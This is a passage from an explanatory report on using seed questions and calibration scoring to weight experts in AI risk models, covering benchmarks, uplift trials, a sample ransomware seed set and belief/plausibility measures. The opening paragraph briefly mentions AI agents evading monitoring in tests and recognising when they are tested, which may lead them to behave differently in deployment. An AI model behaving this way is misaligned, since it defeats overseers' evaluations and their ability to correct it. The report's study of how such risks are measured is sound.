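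The seed for loss of control is the weakest. An agent may try to evade monitoring in a test, but a real loss of control would also depend on whether the attempt worked and whether anyone noticed in time. The agent may also behave differently outside the test. Workshop participants were concerned that AI systems can recognise when they are being tested.

Much of this information is confidential. The workshop participants wanted an independent body to collect it, and they cited NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which grew out of companies' reluctance to share data directly with regulators. However, seed questions require much less disclosure than most oversight does. An insurer unwilling to hand over its claims files might agree to release ten medians one month after the experts had answered.

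### Five tests for a seed

A good set of seeds should pass five tests:

1. The experts don't know the answers and can't look them up.
2. The questions call for the same judgement as the targets.
3. There are at least ten of them.
4. The answers don't all depend on one cause.
5. The questions are still relevant when the experts answer them.

No candidate clearly passes all five:

| Candidate | Unknown to experts | Same judgement | Ten or more | Separate causes | Still relevant |
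|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished evaluation scores | Mostly | No | Yes | No | Briefly |
| Uplift trials before release | Mostly | Yes, for uplift | Only with several results per trial | Partly | Partly |
| Insurers' and police counts | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Patching times | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Red-team results | Mostly | Yes, for attack steps and safeguards | Hard to find | Partly | Briefly |
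| Short-run forecasts | Yes | Depends on the question | Yes | Depends on the question | Yes |

Unpublished evaluation scores are probably the easiest to obtain, because developers test every major model before release. But like other benchmark results, they measure ability, not harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that the scores can change with small differences in the instructions, and that testers may give a model weaker tools than its users will have later. An expert could therefore misjudge a score by making wrong assumptions about how the testers ran the evaluation.

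Uplift trials come much closer to a target question. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the design of the laboratory trial whose results surprised forecasters. The researchers registered the trial before participants started and the analysis plan before unblinding, which left little room to redefine the answers afterwards. The novices attended 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, so there would have been plenty of time to question a panel. With five tasks and two groups, the trial could supply ten completion rates, although many of them would depend on the same novices and AI models.

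The trial also shows how experts could learn the answers to seed questions in advance. Its advisory board, which authorised publication, included experts in biosecurity, virology and national security. An analyst would want such people on a panel about biological risk, but would have to exclude any who had seen the results.

The results of one trial may also be a poor guide to those of another. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that, on eight sets of biology tasks that need no laboratory, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The laboratory trial found no significant benefit. Someone who expects large uplift would do well on seeds from the computer tasks and badly on seeds from the laboratory, and a sceptic would do the opposite. If an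 analyst had access to only one of the trials, the experts' weights would depend largely on which trial it was.

Another good seed question from the computer study is whether novices using language models did at least as well as the models working alone. They often did worse, so anyone who assumed that adding a person could not lower performance would have answered wrongly.

The best seeds for attempts and damage are probably the counts and losses that police and insurers record. But Jackson and colleagues report that damage estimates vary widely between sources and that the portals tracking software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a part. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the main databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports. A seed question should therefore ask what figure a named report will give. Such a question has a definite answer, but it partly rewards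 experts for knowing how victims report crimes.

The time organisations take to install security fixes affects how long attackers can exploit a known flaw. A security company could supply dozens of these patching times from different products. But AI can help people find flaws as well as repair them, so last year's times may soon be misleading.

Red-team results come from people an organisation asks to attack its own systems. They show whether an attack works, which is the information needed for the model, but ten comparable results may be hard to find. Ziosi and colleagues note that many AI safeguards lack sustained evidence from real use, so results from a few weeks of testing may be the only evidence available.

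Short-run forecasts pass the first test because nobody knows the answers yet. An analyst can write them about almost any of the seven quantities, but has to wait for the results before calculating weights. The 2022 forecasting tournament also gives little reason to think that forecasters who are more accurate on such questions give better estimates of long-run risk.

### The jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores

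ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, is a benchmark of 135 game-like environments in which a player has to work out what to do. ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, compared with a human baseline of 100%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% later that year.

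If an analyst had asked a panel in the spring to predict the best score by the autumn, most of the experts would probably have set their 95% quantiles far below 60%. Each of them would have missed only one question. But suppose the analyst had used ten seeds, each about the best score on a different reasoning benchmark. A general improvement in reasoning would raise many of the scores together. For one expert, six answers might fall above the 95% quantile, three between the median and that quantile, and one below the median. That expert's calibration score would be about 0.00002, even though the expert's only mistake was to underestimate how fast AI would improve.

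Rewording the questions wouldn't fix this. If the analyst had asked for failure rates instead of success rates on four of the ten, three of the misses could have fallen below the 5% quantile and the score could have risen to 0.0018, even though the expert's beliefs and the evidence would be the same.

Such a set contains little evidence, according to Calleo's limit on the effective number of seeds. If the correlation between every pair of answers is at least 0.5, ten seeds count as at most 4.5 independent ones, 50 count as at most 6.5, and no number of seeds counts as more than about 7. With a correction for this, the expert's score would be at least 0.01, so the evidence of poor calibration would be much weaker.

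The analyst can't use the correction to decide which experts to trust. After a shared surprise, most of the weight would go to the experts who had expected the fastest progress or given the widest ranges.

The same benchmark shows how quickly a seed question can become too easy. In the spring, predicting a score on it required a view about whether AI could cope with unfamiliar games. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 99.9% with a setup that let it reuse its earlier reasoning. The best guess for the next model's score with that setup is now obvious, so the question can't distinguish good forecasters from bad ones. A panel can easily take several months to organise, so a question could become too easy between being written and being asked.

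The question would also have to specify the setup. For the same model on the same benchmark, an expert's 90% range of 50% to 80% would have contained the score under the standard setup but not under the other.

### Why rare events need hundreds of questions

Many of the probabilities in an AI risk model are small. If an event has a true rate of *q*, the chance that it happens at least once in *n* independent cases is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For this to reach 95%, the analyst needs

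*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *q*).

| True rate | Questions needed for a 95% chance of at least one event |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Seed questions about rare events provide little evidence about which expert is right until one of the events happens. Suppose one expert gives each event a 1% chance and another gives 0.1%. If none of 12 events happens, the evidence favours the lower estimate by only 1.1 to 1. If none of 300 happens, it favours the lower estimate by about 15 to 1, which is useful, but no panel will answer 300 seed questions. The calculation also assumes that the events are independent. Three hundred questions about AI accidents in the same year would provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent questions.

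One way around this is to ask about the steps that lead to the event. If a disaster requires three steps with chances of 20%, 10% and 5%, its overall chance is 0.1%. An analyst would need about 100 questions to have a good chance of seeing each step happen at least once, instead of 3,000 to see the disaster. That is still a lot of questions, and they don't test whether the experts understand how the steps are related. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models treat their parameters as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. A model with ten parameters has 45 pairs of parameters that could be related. For loss of control, there are no similar past events to help analysts work out the steps.

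An analyst could also ask how many of 10,000 dangerous requests got through a filter, rather than asking for the chance that the filter fails. If the true failure rate is 1%, about 100 will get through, and the classical model can score the experts' ranges in the usual way.

This works for the filter's failure rate, but the risk model may need the chance that a determined attacker eventually gets through. A filter that blocks 99% of independent attempts has about a 95% chance of failing at least once in 300 attempts. Real attackers also learn from their failures, as Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) note in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, so 95% could be too low.

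### A sample set for a cyberattack model

The following 12 questions could serve as seeds for a model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. They come from several kinds of organisation so that one surprise is less likely to affect them all:

| | Seed question | Source of the answer | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How many ransomware groups will be active next quarter? | Security company's report | Actors |
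| 2 | How many of them will be new? | Security company's report | Actors |
| 3 | How many ransomware attacks will businesses report next quarter? | Police | Attempts |
| 4 | How many victims will the most active group name on its website? | Security company's records | Attempts |
| 5 | What share of staff clicked a link in the latest simulated scam email? | Training company | Success at a step |
| 6 | In what share of last quarter's break-in tests did testers gain administrator access? | Testing company | Success at a step |
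| 7 | What was the median time customers took to install a critical security fix? | Software company | Success at a step |
| 8 | What was the median ransom paid in claims closed last quarter? | Insurer | Damage |
| 9 | For how many days did the median victim stop trading? | Insurer | Damage |
| 10 | What share of victims restored their files from backups? | Recovery company | Damage |
| 11 | How much did a language model raise novices' completion rate in an unpublished hacking trial? | Trial organisers | Uplift |
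| 12 | What share of a secret set of malicious requests did a new model refuse? | Outside testers | Safeguards |

Seed questions would add little to the experts' workload. Each expert in the earlier ransomware study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, gave 100 sets of estimates over two rounds. Those estimates did not use fixed quantiles, so an analyst using the classical model would have to ask for the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles on both the seeds and the targets.

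The set could expose serious overconfidence if the answers are close to independent. Suppose an expert's 90% ranges miss six of the 12 answers, three on each side, and the other six answers are split evenly around the medians. The expert's calibration score is then 0.007. But if every pair of answers has a correlation of at least 0.5, the 12 seeds count as fewer than five independent seeds, and the corrected score is at least 0.18, which would give the analyst no good reason to penalise the expert.

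The set has no questions about loss of control. It also has none about how AI will change the number of groups or attacks, though these are among the quantities on which the nine human experts disagreed most. The only uplift question is about novices, so it doesn't show which experts understand what AI does for skilled criminals. The damage questions use medians and typical cases, but a few enormous attacks could account for much of the expected loss. No question tests how the quantities depend on one another.

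### Whether to turn the scores into weights

There is a good case for asking the seed questions even if nobody uses the scores as weights. If cybersecurity experts resemble those whom Calleo rescored, about seven on a panel of nine would have calibration scores below 0.05, and an analyst could not tell which seven without the seed questions. The analyst could also report how many of the 12 answers fell within the pooled 90% ranges, which is the kind of partial validation that the workshop paper recommends.

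Touzet and colleagues advise training experts to calibrate their probabilities and name calibrated expert judgement as a priority for future work. Seed questions would show whether the training had worked. Lorenz and Fritz list performance weighting among the standard methods in high-stakes fields. This overstates how widely people use it, since one of their examples, the NRC's 1990 reactor assessment, weighted its experts equally.

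The case against weighting is that the scores may measure the wrong skill, since most of the 12 seeds are about ordinary cybercrime topics such as scam emails and backups. Suppose a police analyst has a calibration score of 0.6 and an AI researcher has one of 0.02, and their ranges are equally informative. With no cut-off, the police analyst gets 97% of the weight. If the police analyst expects AI to increase attacks by 5% and the researcher expects it to double them, the average forecast is an increase of about 53% with equal weights but only 8% with performance weights.

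The researcher may well be overconfident about uplift too. But as with the ice-sheet experts, that is a reason to widen the researcher's range, not to move the central estimate. Workshop participants said that few people understand both AI development and a field such as cybersecurity, and these seeds mainly test whether someone understands the field.

The weights would also look more objective than they are. Touzet and colleagues warn that people tend to give numbers too much influence when they seem precise, even if their relevance is doubtful. Readers could easily make this mistake with a weight of 97%, because it comes from a formula and real data. They would have to look at the seed questions to see that the weight has little to do with AI.

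AI developers also have a conflict of interest. They have the answers to many of the most relevant seed questions, so they could influence which experts get more weight by choosing which results to offer. A company that wanted low risk estimates could supply questions on which AI had recently done worse than expected. Jackson and colleagues argue that an organisation should not both provide services to a developer and audit it. For similar reasons, somebody independent of the developers should choose the seeds.

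An analyst could reduce this problem by using separate weights for separate parts of the model. For example, the seeds on damage could set the weights for estimates of damage, while estimates of uplift kept equal weights until there were enough trials. But three seeds on damage are far too few to set reliable weights, so each part would need ten or more seeds of its own.

### How a panel of 272 experts combined its answers

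The largest recent panel on AI risk had no seed questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. The survey covered 24 types of risk, and each expert rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy.

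Saeri and colleagues averaged the answers, which gave equal weight to everyone who had rated a risk. Assuming organisations took no further measures against AI risks, respondents on average put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 types of risk. The average was highest for AI with dangerous capabilities, at 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%).

The confidence interval shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how close the experts are to the truth. The researchers say the figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They also acknowledge that the panel members specialize in AI risk but have no record of accurate forecasts, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried.

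Weighting the experts could change an average like this substantially, because they disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe and a mean can depend heavily on a minority. Suppose a fifth of a panel gives a 90% chance and everyone else gives 4%. With equal weights, the mean is about 21%. If the fifth who gave 90% received only 5% of the weight, the mean would be about 8%.

Some seed questions could come from the study's harm scale. While testing it, the researchers raised the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage a year. Analysts could therefore ask the panel to predict next year's recorded losses from AI-enabled fraud, or the number of incidents at the lower levels of harm. This would identify experts who are overconfident about familiar harms. There are far fewer recorded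 losses or incidents to ask about for a risk such as AI pursuing its own goals against human wishes.

### Belief and plausibility instead of one probability

Some analysts would prefer to stop asking for a single probability when there is so little evidence. Andrew Lohn, who also contributed to the workshop paper, proposes an alternative in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a May 2026 paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University. Lohn (2026) explains it with a six-sided die. You have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. What can you say about the next roll?

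Lohn distinguishes two quantities from the ordinary probability:

- **Belief** is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. One side definitely has a star, so the belief in a star is 1/6.
- **Plausibility** is what remains after removing the evidence against it. Two sides are definitely blank, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6.

The difference between them, 3/6, measures ignorance. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star, but that number doesn't show that half the die is unknown.

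For AI, Lohn suggests that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers are the expert's certainty for (*C*) and against (*N*), and the remainder, 1 − *C* − *N*, is ignorance. Belief is *C* and plausibility is 1 − *N*. If an analyst needs a single probability, it is *C*/(*C* + *N*).

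Two groups with very different probabilities could then have the same belief. Lohn gives this hypothetical breakdown for sceptics who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and concerned experts who put it at 25%:

| | Certainty for (belief) | Certainty against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned experts | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

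In this example, the groups agree about the evidence for a catastrophe and disagree about the evidence against it. A single probability from each group would make it look as though the concerned experts had much stronger evidence of danger. Nobody asked the real groups these questions, so their answers might be quite different.

The proposal helps show which parts of a risk model have little evidence behind them. An expert could report moderate ignorance about ransomware payments and almost total ignorance about loss of control. Quantiles can express uncertainty too, but a very wide range doesn't show whether the expert has conflicting evidence or hardly any.

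Combining several experts' answers is more difficult. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20%. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, the standard rule for independent experts gives a combined belief of 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 32%. If the rest is belief that there will be no catastrophe, the same rule gives 4.2%. An analyst with only the two original numbers could reach either result, so the extra questions matter.

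Assuming that the experts are independent is also risky. Ten experts who are each 15% certain and otherwise ignorant would produce a combined belief of 80%. That could make sense if they had ten separate pieces of evidence, but it would be absurd if they had all read the same papers. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn recommends a different rule that works more like an average.

Seed questions could have a role here, because Lohn lets the analyst adjust each expert's answer for reliability. If an expert is 20% certain of a catastrophe and 80% certain there won't be one, and the analyst considers the expert 30% reliable, the figures shrink to 6% and 24%, and the remaining 70% is assigned to ignorance. The advantage over the classical model is that doubt about an expert increases the stated uncertainty, whereas lowering an expert's weight in the classical model mostly shifts influence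 to other experts.

But the analyst still needs a source for the 30%. A calibration score can't be used directly, because it is the p-value of a test on a whole set of answers, not the chance that the expert is right about a particular one. Belief and plausibility are also harder to check against outcomes than quantiles are. The die landing on a star doesn't show whether 1/6 was the right belief. Lohn accepts that experts have had more practice with probabilities and may be more accurate with them, and defends the proposal mainly as a better way to think and communicate about risk.
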